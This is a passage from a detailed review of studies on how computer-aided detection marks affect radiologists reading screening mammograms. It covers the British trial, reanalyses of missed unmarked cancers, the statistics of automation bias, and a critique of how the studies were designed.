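Marks could also affect how radiologists judge an abnormality once they have found it. Zheng and colleagues tested this by using the readers' malignancy ratings to calculate the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more likely to be malignant than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The area was between 0.68 and 0.70 in all five conditions, with no significant differences. The marks changed which abnormalities readers reported, but had no measurable effect on how well they told malignant ones from benign ones.

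One would expect this from marks that carry no information about malignancy. The comparison also covers only the abnormalities that readers reported, which differed between conditions. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004) studied both tasks again, this time for masses only, in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*.

The result does not rule out that readers notice a faint shadow and dismiss it because it has no mark. A reader who did this would not have clicked on the shadow, so the researchers would have counted it as undetected.

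### What choosing the marks makes possible

Taplin and colleagues later measured how much harder it was to find the cancers that one commercial system left unmarked, in a study described in Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*. Even without seeing the marks, radiologists found only 37.4% of the cancers the software left unmarked, compared with 82.7% of those it marked. Marking abnormalities at random removes this difference in difficulty, provided enough are left unmarked for chance differences to average out.

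It also lets researchers change one kind of error at a time. Lowering a product's threshold changes both kinds together, so a study of the new version cannot show which one affected the readers. In Pittsburgh, researchers quadrupled the number of false marks without changing the share of abnormalities marked. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes a later experiment with even more control, in which researchers pasted masses into normal mammograms for untrained volunteers to find.

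Real software tends to leave faint cancers unmarked, and a reader may dismiss a faint shadow more quickly than an obvious lump. The Pittsburgh software instead left abnormalities unmarked at random, although nearly all the abnormalities in the set were subtle. The size of the effect could therefore differ with a real product, even one that marked the same share of cancers.

### Differences from ordinary screening

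Seven in ten of the cases were abnormal, and readers behave differently when they expect so many abnormal cases. In an earlier report on the Army project, Gur (2002) described five radiologists who read 310 ordinary screening cases on a workstation. They recalled an average of 38.8% of the women, compared with 13.5% when radiologists had read the same cases in the clinic. Gur's explanation was that the readers assumed the set contained many cancers, knew their decisions would not affect anyone's care, and had no earlier images or reports for comparison.

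All three reasons also apply to the 2001 experiment, which may therefore have exaggerated the influence of the marks. The quality of the marks mattered most when readers were willing to report doubtful areas and little when they were strict. Radiologists in the clinic are much stricter than those who used Gur's workstation.

The images were also poorer than those in a clinic. Readers viewed digitised films on a computer screen, at reduced resolution unless they zoomed in, and could not adjust the contrast or consult the original films. They saw only one view of each breast, so they could not check a doubtful shadow in a second view. Zheng and colleagues thought that the lack of film could have been a significant reason for the low detection rates, especially for microcalcifications. Marks can help more when readers are struggling to see, so the gain from good marks is hard to generalise to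 modern displays.

Finally, the readers had little time to get used to the marks, because the marks' quality could change from one session of 30 cases to the next. Zheng and colleagues believed that the effects would have been larger if readers had finished all the cases in one condition before starting another. That is plausible for accurate marks, which readers might come to rely on. But when marks miss half of all abnormalities, practice could make the effects smaller, as readers learn that an unmarked area still needs a careful search.

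## The British trial that found no average effect and its follow-ups

A British trial of the same period tested an unmodified commercial product on mammograms from the national screening programme, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers had chosen which abnormalities to mark. The trial's organisers wanted to know whether radiographers and other less qualified readers could replace a radiologist as second reader with help from CAD. They found no measurable effect of the marks, good or bad. Researchers at City University in London then reanalysed the data, ran two more experiments, and argued that the average hid poorer detection of unmarked cancers.

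### Fifty readers and 180 cases

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial, which the National Health Service funded through its Health Technology Assessment programme. The researchers had published the main result in the *British Journal of Radiology* a year earlier. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians took part at five screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002.

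The readers interpreted 180 cases, 60 of which had cancer. Screening had detected 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that screening had missed but that a panel of radiologists later judged to be visible on the mammograms. The software was version 2.2 of the R2 ImageChecker, a later release of the product the FDA had approved in 1998.

The trial had a crossover design, with at least a week between the two readings and a random order for each reader. The marks were on a printout. Beforehand, the researchers told readers how many marks to expect, showed them the kinds of case in which the software often goes wrong, and instructed them to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks.

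Readers recalled 75.8% of the cancers when they could see the computer's marks and 75.3% when they could not. They wrongly recalled 18.2% of the normal cases with the marks and 18.3% without them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Taylor and colleagues then tried a set of 120 cases designed to favour the software. Each of its 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers preferred cancers that the software marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with the software, an increase that just fell short of statistical significance (the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4). Taylor and colleagues suggested that the software produced too many false marks and was poor at finding subtle cancers. They also pointed out that the marks could not help readers decide whether something they had already seen was cancer,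 although the City University researchers came to suspect that readers were using them that way.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

*Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) sorted the decisions from the 180-case trial by what the software had marked.

| Cases | Number | Recalled with marks | Recalled without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
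| Marked cancers | 45 | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| Unmarked cancers | 15 | 40.6% | 42.9% |
| Normal cases with marks | 99 | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Normal cases without marks | 21 | 9.7% | 15.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Readers recalled fewer healthy women when the printout had no marks, an effect nobody had designed the software to produce.

Sensitivity rose by 1.6 points for marked cancers and fell by 2.3 points for unmarked ones. Three-quarters of the cancers were marked, so the net-effect formula gives a gain of about 0.6 points, which is far too small for the trial to detect.

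The loss on unmarked cancers could easily be due to chance. Readers got an unmarked cancer right unaided and wrong with the software 89 times, and did the reverse 73 times. McNemar's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.2. For marked cancers, 113 decisions got worse with the software and 147 got better. Alberdi and colleagues found that the balance between better and worse decisions differed between marked and unmarked cancers (p = 0.03). The difference was still barely significant (p = 0.045) when they treated each cancer as a single observation. So readers did respond to whether the software was right, but this doesn't quite show that they missed more unmarked cancers with the software, because a gain on marked cancers could produce much of the difference.

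The same counts show that the software helped so little mainly because readers still missed cancers it had marked. Unaided readers missed cancers 741 times, and the software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those readings. If readers had recalled every marked cancer and lost nothing elsewhere, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. With the marks in front of them, they still missed marked cancers 279 times, presumably because they took correct marks for false ones. They missed unmarked cancers only about 18 more times than they had without the software.

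### A test set built from the software's misses

The trial included about 15 unmarked cancers, too few for a firm estimate of how readers respond to them. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The manufacturer supplied the cases from the collection it used to train the software. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, placed marks only in the wrong place in 11, and placed no marks in nine.

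The researchers did not want readers to notice how often the software was now failing, since that might have changed how they used it. They presented the set as a continuation of the trial, kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in earlier sets, and included only slightly more cancers overall. They could not disguise the number of blank printouts, which had been much rarer in the trial. Of the 60 printouts, 27 were blank, including those for 18 of the 30 normal cases (the paper's text puts the software's specificity at 27%, but its breakdown of the cases gives 60%).

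Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD marks. The researchers hadn't planned a comparison with unaided reading because they only wanted to know how often readers make mistakes when the software does. But the readers' sensitivity was just 52%, so the researchers wondered whether the cancers were impossible to see or the marks had misled the readers. They recruited 19 other readers to interpret the same films without CAD.

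| Cases | Number | Correct with CAD | Correct without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancers | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Cancers with no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| Normal cases with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| Normal cases with no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

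The losses on both groups of unmarked cancers and the gain on normal cases with no marks were statistically significant; the other two differences were not. Across all 30 cancers, sensitivity was 52% with CAD and 68% without.

Six of the most experienced unaided readers reviewed the films again, this time knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used these reviews to class six cancers as probably undetectable by mammography. Without those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For cancers with no marks, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without, and for cancers with misplaced marks, it was 55% with CAD and 67% without. All of these differences remained significant.

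Removing the six cases leaves only five cancers with no marks, so the 21-point gap depends heavily on which five they were. About half of the aided readers' correct decisions on these five came from a single cancer, which 16 of the 20 readers recalled. The significance tests compare two groups of readers on these films and don't account for how much the results might change with a different few cancers.

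The excluded cancers were also probably not completely invisible. The published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled the four excluded cases without marks about 36% of the time, three times as often as normal cases without marks. Some readers may have seen a trace of the cancer, or the dense breasts and poor-quality films may have made them uneasy. Aided readers recalled the same four cases about 6% of the time, the same rate as for normal cases without marks.

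### Different readers or different marks

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the unaided experiment only after seeing the aided results. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided readers. This could have favoured the aided group, although radiologists and radiographers had performed about equally well in the trial. Aided readers also had a printed copy of the mammogram to write on, while unaided readers had only an outline diagram of the breasts.

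Correctly placed marks should help readers, or at worst do nothing, yet the aided group did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers. This may be chance. But if the groups really differed, for example because the aided readers were more reluctant to recall anyone, that would also have lowered their results on unmarked cancers. Subtracting 9 points from the aided group's losses on unmarked cancers leaves a loss of 16 points for cancers with no marks and 4 for those with misplaced marks. This crude adjustment suggests that the results from blank printouts are stronger evidence than those from misplaced marks.

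Reluctance to recall patients may also explain why readers missed more cancers in cases that CAD left unmarked. With CAD, readers correctly dismissed 94% of unmarked normal cases, up from 88% without it. In the simple bell-curve model of signal detection, a threshold strict enough to produce that change would lower sensitivity from 54% to about 39%, even if readers remained just as able to see cancer. The observed sensitivity was 33%. Most of the drop in unmarked cases is therefore what one would expect if readers had demanded stronger grounds for recall whenever the software found nothing, which would also explain the improvement on normal cases.

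Few readers seem to have realised that the software had become worse. Only ten of the 20 returned the final questionnaire. Eight of them thought the new set had no more cancers than the earlier ones, eight thought it was no harder to read, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. The readers relied on trust they had built up when the software was performing much better. The set was unrealistic in that the software missed two cancers in three, which would not happen in a clinic. But readers in a clinic also rely on trust built up on other cases when they come to an unmarked cancer, so hiding the change made the experiment more realistic in that respect.

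Gilbert and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their own British data. Their readers recalled 29 of 193 women whose cancers the software had not marked, and they took this as evidence that the absence of a correct mark had not misled anyone. The 29 recalls show that readers were sometimes willing to act without a mark. But the same readers never interpreted those cases without CAD, so it is unknown whether they would have recalled more women without it. The readers had trained for two months on sets in which cancer became steadily rarer, and they recorded their findings before viewing the software's marks. Both steps could have made them less dependent on the software than the City University readers.

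### Searching less or dismissing more

In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues thought it likely that readers with a blank printout sometimes searched less carefully and sometimes dismissed a doubtful finding they had already noticed. A year later, they reported finding no evidence of reduced attention in either the trial or the follow-ups, but they had seen readers cite a missing mark as a reason not to recall a woman.

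That evidence came from about a month of observation, during the trial and in everyday screening, in which researchers filmed readers thinking aloud as they worked. Readers wanted to know why the software had marked particular areas. Over time they formed expectations about what it would and would not mark, and they often said they had expected a particular mark before they saw it. Because readers can't talk about a shadow they never noticed, thinking aloud reveals findings they dismissed but hardly ever those they overlooked. This difference in the evidence is therefore a poor guide to which is more common.

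In their 2008 analysis of the trial's paper reports, Alberdi and colleagues also counted how often readers noted a sign of cancer at all, even with a low rating. If marks affected only how readers judged signs they had already seen, the ratings should fall while the number of signs noted stayed the same. For signs that the software had not marked correctly, the share noted at all fell by 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.7-point fall in the share rated suspicious. Taken at face value, this favours the view that readers noticed less. However, readers were asked to record features that suggested cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who saw a faint sign and dismissed it might well have written nothing.

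Marks did make readers more suspicious. When readers could see a false mark, they were 12.3 percentage points more likely to note the harmless area beneath it and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. AuntMinnieEurope reported that when Alberdi presented these results at a conference, a radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD disputed that this was a misuse. The radiologist said that raising suspicion about a marked area "is exactly what CAD is for". If a mark should raise suspicion, it is hard to argue that the absence of one should have no effect.

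### When a missing mark is evidence

Alberdi and colleagues similarly argued that readers who relied on the absence of a mark might be behaving rationally, and that a rule against being influenced by it was "possibly psychologically impossible to satisfy as well as normatively incorrect".

The usual measure of how much an observation should change someone's mind is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a blank printout if the woman has cancer) / (chance of a blank printout if she does not).

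The odds of cancer after seeing a blank printout are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a blank printout provides no information about whether cancer is present, and a ratio near 0 means that it almost rules cancer out.

The trial divided its cases into three sets of 60, and each set included one or two cancers with no marks, for a total of four or five of the 60 cancers in the trial (7% to 8%). Of the 120 normal cases, 21 had no marks (17.5%). The likelihood ratio for a blank printout is therefore between 0.38 and 0.48, which means a blank printout reduced the odds of cancer by more than half. In a screening population where 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, 3 or 4 in 1,000 of those with blank printouts would have it. The estimate of the ratio is rough because so few cancers were unmarked, and its 95% confidence interval extends from below 0.2 to slightly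 above 1.

In the follow-up set, the ratio was 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5. A blank printout was about as informative as it had been in the trial, but a larger proportion of the women had cancer. Nine of the 27 blank printouts in the follow-up belonged to women with cancer, compared with about one in six in the trial. Readers could have judged the software's accuracy perfectly and still been far too relaxed about blank printouts, because they had not realised how many cancers the set contained.

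A single ratio also averages over very different kinds of cancer. In Gilbert and colleagues' sample, the software correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that the original screening had found, so at most 6% of them had no marks, compared with 36% of normal cases. The ratio for those cancers is below 0.2. For all 312 cancers with complete data, most of which were diagnosed later, it is 35% divided by 36%, or almost exactly 1. The absence of marks was therefore good evidence against the cancers that readers were already finding, but almost no evidence against cancer in general.

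Readers and software tend to miss the same cancers. In the trial's unaided readings, the software had left the cancer unmarked in 14% of those that ended in a correct recall and 58% of those that ended in a miss. A faint shadow that makes a reader hesitate is probably also hard for the software to detect. The faintness has already lowered the reader's suspicion, and it is also why the mark is missing, so treating the missing mark as separate evidence counts the faintness twice.

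Suppose the software leaves 70% of harmless but suspicious-looking shadows unmarked (an invented figure, since the trial did not measure it). It left 25% of all cancers unmarked, but 58% of the cancers that readers tend to miss. The likelihood ratio for a missing mark on a shadow is therefore 0.25 / 0.70, or 0.36, on average, and 0.58 / 0.70, or 0.83, for these harder cancers. Suppose also that a reader puts a woman's chance of cancer at 20% and recalls anyone above 10%. Applying the average ratio lowers her chance to 8%, so the reader does not recall her, but applying the ratio for harder cancers lowers it only to 17%, so the reader does.

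Alberdi and colleagues suggested giving readers a rule of thumb for roughly how much weight to give a missing mark. By this reasoning, the rule would need to vary with the finding. Readers could take a fair amount of reassurance from a missing mark on a lump that the software ought to have caught, but very little from one on a faint shadow, which is the kind of finding they mainly seem to want reassurance about.

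Whether the habit is worthwhile also depends on the balance between missed cancers and avoided recalls. If 30 of 10,000 women with blank printouts have cancer, readers who changed their behaviour as much as the follow-up groups differed would miss six to eight more of those cancers and spare about 600 healthy women a recall. They would spare many fewer women in practice, because readers recall far fewer healthy women in ordinary screening than in experiments. Gilbert and colleagues' readers, who worked with a realistic mix of cases, recalled 5% of normal cases, compared with 18% in the trial.

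### The best readers and the hardest cancers

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the trial to see whether the marks affected some readers differently from others. They gave each cancer a difficulty score *d*, the share of readers who missed it unaided. They scored each reader's skill, *s*, as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that a reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

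They then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the aided readings and one to the unaided. Each predicts the probability *p* that a reader of skill *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*, through an equation of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = a polynomial in *d* and *s*.

The polynomial could include squares, cubes and products of the two rescaled scores. A stepwise procedure added or removed terms one at a time, keeping a term only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The estimated effect of CAD for any combination of reader and cancer is the aided probability minus the unaided one.

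A plot of the estimates across all combinations of reader skill and cancer difficulty showed gains for moderately skilled readers on easier cancers and losses for the most skilled readers on harder ones. The researchers used the plot to choose cutoffs at *s* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.5, then analysed the raw decisions. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

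The second figure, a fall of 14.5 points, comes from a small number of decisions. Unaided, the six readers recalled the harder cancers in 36 of 89 readings, and a fall of that size is about 13 readings.

Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the plot and put them where the contrast was greatest. The confidence intervals don't account for that choice, so the result looks firmer than it is. Taylor and colleagues had already looked for a difference between more and less able readers in the same data and found none. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

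Regression towards the mean is a further problem. The six readers were classed as the most skilled based on their unaided readings, which were also the baseline for measuring their loss, so some of them had probably scored above their usual level. The other 44 readers recalled the harder cancers 29% of the time unaided. In the extreme case where the six were really no better than that on these cancers, they would be expected to recall 26 of 89 on a second attempt, with or without marks, and regression alone would account for 10 of the 13 lost decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that the bias is small, because skill as they measured it had no significant correlation with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak evidence of no correlation with only 50 readers.

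Selecting cancers by difficulty creates a bias in the opposite direction. Cancers that readers missed unusually often in the unaided readings should be caught more often the second time, yet the six readers did worse on them. Regression towards the mean therefore cannot easily explain the whole pattern, and the loss may well be real even if the estimate of 14.5 points is too high.

It is less clear that missing marks caused it. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. (These total 41, but the paper elsewhere gives 45. Even if the other four were all harder cancers, the software would have marked only about half of that group.) The best readers would be expected to miss more of the harder cancers if they were taking a missing mark as reassurance. But when the researchers analysed marked and unmarked cancers separately, they found no significant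 change for these six readers in either group.

Some of the estimates suggest a cause other than missing marks. When fitted only to correctly marked cancers, the regression predicts that CAD lowers the most skilled reader's chance of recalling a moderately difficult one from 71% to 28%. A drop that large is hard to believe, and it comes from the edge of the data, where there was only one reader. The 2008 analysis of individual signs of cancer is less prone to regression towards the mean, because it measured skill over the aided and unaided readings together. It also found that the most effective 10% to 20% of readers did worse with CAD on correctly marked signs of moderate difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that the marks may distract these readers, or that after seeing so many false marks, they become less suspicious of a doubtful area that is marked.

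## Other reader studies of commercial software

The British trial and its follow-ups tested one product, and their films included few unmarked cancers. Reader studies in the United States, Italy and elsewhere in Britain used other readers and films, and some also used other software. Two of them found no change in overall sensitivity and two found a gain. As in the British trial, these averages don't show whether readers missed more unmarked cancers with the software or mainly dismissed correct marks.

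### A loss confined to unmarked cancers

Taplin and colleagues (2006) measured how much harder unmarked cancers are to find and also tested how the marks affected readers. Nineteen radiologists read 341 screening mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. Of the women, 114 developed breast cancer within a year of the mammogram, 113 developed it during the second year, and 114 stayed free of cancer for two years.

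Patient Care Online reported that sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. Among visible masses, sensitivity barely changed for cancers the software had marked, from 82.7% to 83.1%, but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for those it had not marked. Readers using CAD therefore missed about one in five of the unmarked cancers they would have recalled without it. The pattern was similar for cancers that appeared in the second year.

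In both periods, the marks' effect on marked cancers differed significantly from their effect on unmarked ones. The British trial found a significant difference of this kind too, but a gain on marked cancers could explain much of it. Here the gain was only 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all of the difference comes from the loss. (If the two groups covered every cancer, overall sensitivity should have fallen by almost 3 points, not 1.2. The comparison probably leaves out cancers that were not visible on the films.)

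Readers also had slightly higher specificity with CAD, so they may have become stricter about recalling anyone. But in the bell-curve model, a threshold strict enough to lower sensitivity for unmarked cancers from 37.4% to 30.1% would also lower it for marked cancers from 82.7% to about 77%. Either the marks offset this loss, or readers were stricter only about findings without a mark. Taplin leaned towards the second explanation, suggesting that radiologists may have been deferring to the software and "believing its interpretation rather than their own".

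### An Italian study that counted only added recalls

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, reported a much better result for the software. They mixed 89 normal mammograms with 31 that the Florence screening programme had read as negative, from women who developed an interval cancer within two years. A reviewer who did not know where the cancers were could clearly see the abnormality on 11 of the 31. The other 20 showed only minimal signs.

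Nineteen radiologists read the set of mammograms unaided, then again one to two weeks later with printouts of the software's marks. Sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the recall rate for women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Both changes were statistically significant.

However, the scoring allowed CAD only to add recalls. If a reader recalled a case unaided, it counted as recalled with CAD too, whatever the reader decided in the second session. A new recall counted only if the software had marked the lesion. Ciatto and colleagues scored the cases this way because it matches the intended use of CAD, but it also means the 42.1% figure could not have been below 32.2%, however badly the marks misled readers.

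The paper's discussion reports that in 304 readings of unmarked cancers, radiologists reported a suspicion 77 times unaided and 31 times with CAD. Subtracting the figures for unmarked cancers from the published totals gives those for marked ones.

| Cancers | Readings | Recalled unaided | Recalled with CAD, as scored | Recalled with CAD, as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 285 | 113 (40%) | 171 (60%) | at most 171 (60%) |
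| Unmarked | 304 | 77 (25%) | 77 (25%) | 31 (10%) |
| All | 589 | 190 (32%) | 248 (42%) | at most 202 (34%) |

(The paper also says that the software marked 16 of the 31 cancers, but its breakdown by type adds up to 15, which fits the 304 readings of the other 16.)

Counting the losses reduces the gain from 10 percentage points to 2, or less if readers also dropped some marked cancers that they had recalled unaided.

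The scoring rule also makes ordinary inconsistency look like a benefit, because a reader who changes their mind at random gets credit for new recalls and no penalty for abandoned ones. The same study shows that a rule that only adds recalls can raise sensitivity without a computer. When the researchers paired up the unaided readers and counted a recall by either one, sensitivity rose to 46.1%, but the pairs recalled 26.1% of women without cancer.

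The 15-point fall on unmarked cancers is twice the fall Taplin found. Inconsistency between a reader's two sessions should produce about as many new recalls as lost ones, and McNemar's test gives a p-value far below 0.001 however the 304 pairs of readings match up. But the test treats the readings as independent, and they come from just 16 cancers. The aided session also always came second, so readers growing stricter with practice could explain some of the fall.

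Not all 77 unaided recalls were real detections, and many may have been lucky guesses about vague findings. Fifteen of the 16 unmarked cancers showed only minimal signs, and unaided readers called them suspicious only slightly more often than they recalled women without cancer. With the printouts, readers' recall rate for unmarked cancers fell to 10%, below their unaided rate for healthy women. They seem to have become reluctant to report faint findings that had no mark, which would make them miss cancers but also spare some healthy women a recall.

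### The presence and size of marks

Gilbert and colleagues also examined how recall varied with the presence and size of CAD marks. Their readers saw the cases only with CAD. The table covers 312 women with cancer and 861 without.

| Examination | Women | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, with a mark on it | 119 | 97 (82%) |
| Cancer, with marks only elsewhere | 85 | 21 (25%) |
| Cancer, with no marks | 108 | 8 (7%) |
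| No cancer, with marks | 555 | 40 (7%) |
| No cancer, with no marks | 306 | 5 (2%) |

Recall followed the marks closely, as it would have even if readers had ignored them. The 25% recall rate for cancers with marks only elsewhere is harder to interpret. False marks may have prompted some of these recalls by luck, but they probably explain only a small part of the difference between 25% and 7%, because among women without cancer, recall was only 5 points higher with marks than without. More likely, many of the cancers with marks only elsewhere were easier to see.

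The software drew a larger mark where it found stronger evidence of an abnormality. Readers recalled 49 of 52 cancers that had a large mass mark on them (94%) and 17 of 24 that had a small one (71%). For calcifications in women with cancer, mark size made no significant difference to recall. In women without cancer, larger marks of both types were associated with more recalls. Readers recalled 5 of the 11 women whose largest calcification mark was large, compared with 2 of the 72 whose calcification marks were small.

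A small mark could reassure a reader in the same way as a missing one, by suggesting that the software rated the area as only slightly suspicious. This could explain why readers dismissed seven masses with small marks, but those masses may just have been the faintest.

### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, focused on a different failure, in which the software correctly marks a cancer but the radiologist dismisses the mark. They used film mammograms from 66 women whose cancers had been missed in practice, along with 234 normal cases. Eight radiologists graded each case before and after seeing the software's marks.

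With CAD, sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, and recalls of the 234 normal cases rose from 76 to 85, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, which covered an early presentation of the results in 2006. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, the average radiologist found 3.75 more cancers after seeing the marks but dismissed correct marks on another 9.25 that they had overlooked. They dismissed 71% of the correct marks that could have helped them. Acting on the marks on all 13 cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

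That percentage covers only cancers the reader had missed on first look. Gilbert's readers failed to recall only 18% of marked cancers, but the original screening had also found most of the marked cancers. Readers could therefore miss few marked cancers overall and still ignore most of the marks on cancers they had missed on first look.

Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?* reports Nishikawa's explanation that radiologists have little reason to trust the marks, because only about one in 2,000 points to a cancer they have missed. A radiologist who dismissed every mark on an area they had already passed over would almost always be right. Useful marks were much more common in the experiment, with roughly 600 false marks and 13 useful ones per reader, yet the radiologists still dismissed most of the useful ones.

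Cole and colleagues (2014) found that radiologists responded even less to marks on digital mammograms. Fourteen radiologists used iCAD's SecondLook on 300 cases, and another 15 used Hologic's R2 ImageChecker Cenova on a different 300 (Yee, 2014, *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*). Half the cases in each set were cancers. The radiologists rated each case first without CAD and then with it.

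| Product | Cancers the software marked | Readers' sensitivity before marks | After marks | Specificity before marks | After marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecondLook | 75% | 49% | 51% | 89% | 87% |
| ImageChecker Cenova | 73% | 51% | 53% | 87% | 86% |

The SecondLook group recalled only 49% of the cancers before seeing the marks, so at least 26% of all the cancers must have been marked by the software but initially missed by the readers. After they saw the marks, sensitivity rose by 2 points. For the other product, at least 22% of the cancers were marked but initially missed, and sensitivity again rose by 2 points. The marks changed readers' cancer ratings in only about 2% of cases. None of the changes in readers' average performance was statistically significant.

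Both studies were sequential, so neither can measure whether expecting marks made the first decision worse. But if Cole's readers had been leaving borderline findings for the software to settle, or skimming the film because they expected help, they should have changed many ratings when correct marks appeared. They changed hardly any, so they probably were not relying on the software much, at least in the experiment.

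The studies differ on whether experience affects how much radiologists benefit from CAD. The less experienced radiologists in Nishikawa's study ignored fewer correct marks, according to Health Imaging. In Cole's study, four radiologists in each group improved significantly, but improvement did not correlate with experience. Neither finding is firm, because Nishikawa's study had eight readers and Cole's had 29.

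### Ignoring marks while relying on their absence

A radiologist who dismisses seven in ten correct marks can still show automation bias by trusting the absence of marks. Alberdi and colleagues borrow two terms from the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley, who call it disuse when people ignore an aid's warnings and misuse when they trust the aid over their own judgment.

Readers know that most marks are wrong, so a mark rarely changes their decision about an area they have already judged harmless. But the more harmless tissue the software marks, the more a missing mark reassures a reader who is unsure about a faint shadow.

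Taplin's results look like a combination of disuse and misuse. Readers missed 17.3% of the marked cancers when reading unaided and 16.9% when they could see the marks, while their sensitivity for unmarked cancers fell by 7.3 points. In the net-effect formula, disuse keeps the gain *g* close to zero and misuse increases the loss *l*.

Nishikawa told Yeager that when the software leaves a suspicious-looking area unmarked, radiologists may instead conclude that it misses cancers and lose confidence in it. A reader who is convinced that a finding is suspicious will probably blame the software, while an undecided reader may dismiss the finding.

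Nishikawa's radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one of the two. The missing second mark may have reassured them, although Nishikawa pointed out that such cancers are often very subtle anyway. In a separate study of digital mammograms by Destounis and colleagues, which Diagnostic Imaging also covered, 65% of masses were marked in only one view. Destounis warned that the software might sway an undecided radiologist against further tests. Case-level analyses would normally count these cancers as marked, so they would not detect any harm from the missing second mark.

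Nishikawa wanted radiologists to take marks more seriously, and suggested that clinics review their missed cancers to see how many the software had marked. That should reduce disuse, but a radiologist who learns from such a review that the software is often right may also become more willing to trust it when it marks nothing. Including the cancers the software had missed would give a fairer picture. Constance Lehman worried about radiologists trusting the absence of marks when she interpreted results from everyday practice, telling the Group Health Research Institute (2015) that they may "ignore suspicious lesions if they are not marked by CAD".

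### Data that could separate the explanations

Results for separate groups of findings can distinguish these habits. The table shows the change each would produce between unaided and aided reading.

| What readers do | Marked cancers | Unmarked cancers | Unmarked harmless findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore marks and their absence | No change | No change | No change |
| Dismiss most marks but find a missing mark reassuring | Little or no gain | Fewer recalls | Fewer recalls |
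| Become stricter about every finding | Fewer recalls | Fewer recalls | Fewer recalls |

Taplin's results fit the middle row best. They could also fit the bottom row if correct marks helped readers find about as many cancers as the stricter threshold made them miss. To check, researchers would need to count the marked cancers that each reader gained and lost. Both counts should be no larger than ordinary inconsistency would produce if readers mostly ignored the marks, but larger if gains were offsetting losses.

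Finding out why readers miss unmarked cancers requires a more detailed record of their judgments. In the aided session, readers would note and rate every questionable area before seeing any marks, then rate it again afterwards. They would also read the same films in a separate session without marks. If a reader initially decided to recall a patient for a suspicious area that was cancer, then withdrew the recall when no mark appeared, the missing mark probably changed the decision. If the reader noted the cancer but initially rated it lower than in the unaided session, they may have been waiting for the software's marks before deciding. If they noted it only in the unaided session, they may have searched less carefully when they expected marks.

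Researchers would again have to count changes in both directions. Asking readers for notes before the marks appear might also make them more careful than usual and so hide the lapse the researchers want to detect.

Taplin's study included the separate unaided session, while readers in Nishikawa's and Cole's studies gave ratings before and after seeing the marks. Even a study with both would miss findings that readers saw and dismissed without writing them down, though eye tracking can help identify some of these. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a more recent study that recorded radiologists' eye movements while they used current AI.

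## Older detection software in routine screening

Radiologists used early CAD systems to read millions of American mammograms, making decisions that affected real patients. If the marks made them miss unmarked cancers in clinics as well as in experiments, sensitivity should have fallen, unless they caught enough extra marked cancers to offset the misses. Researchers looked for changes through four main comparisons: decisions before and after the marks appeared, clinics before and after they bought the software, the same radiologists with and without it, and one reader using CAD against two readers without it.

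### Adoption in the United States

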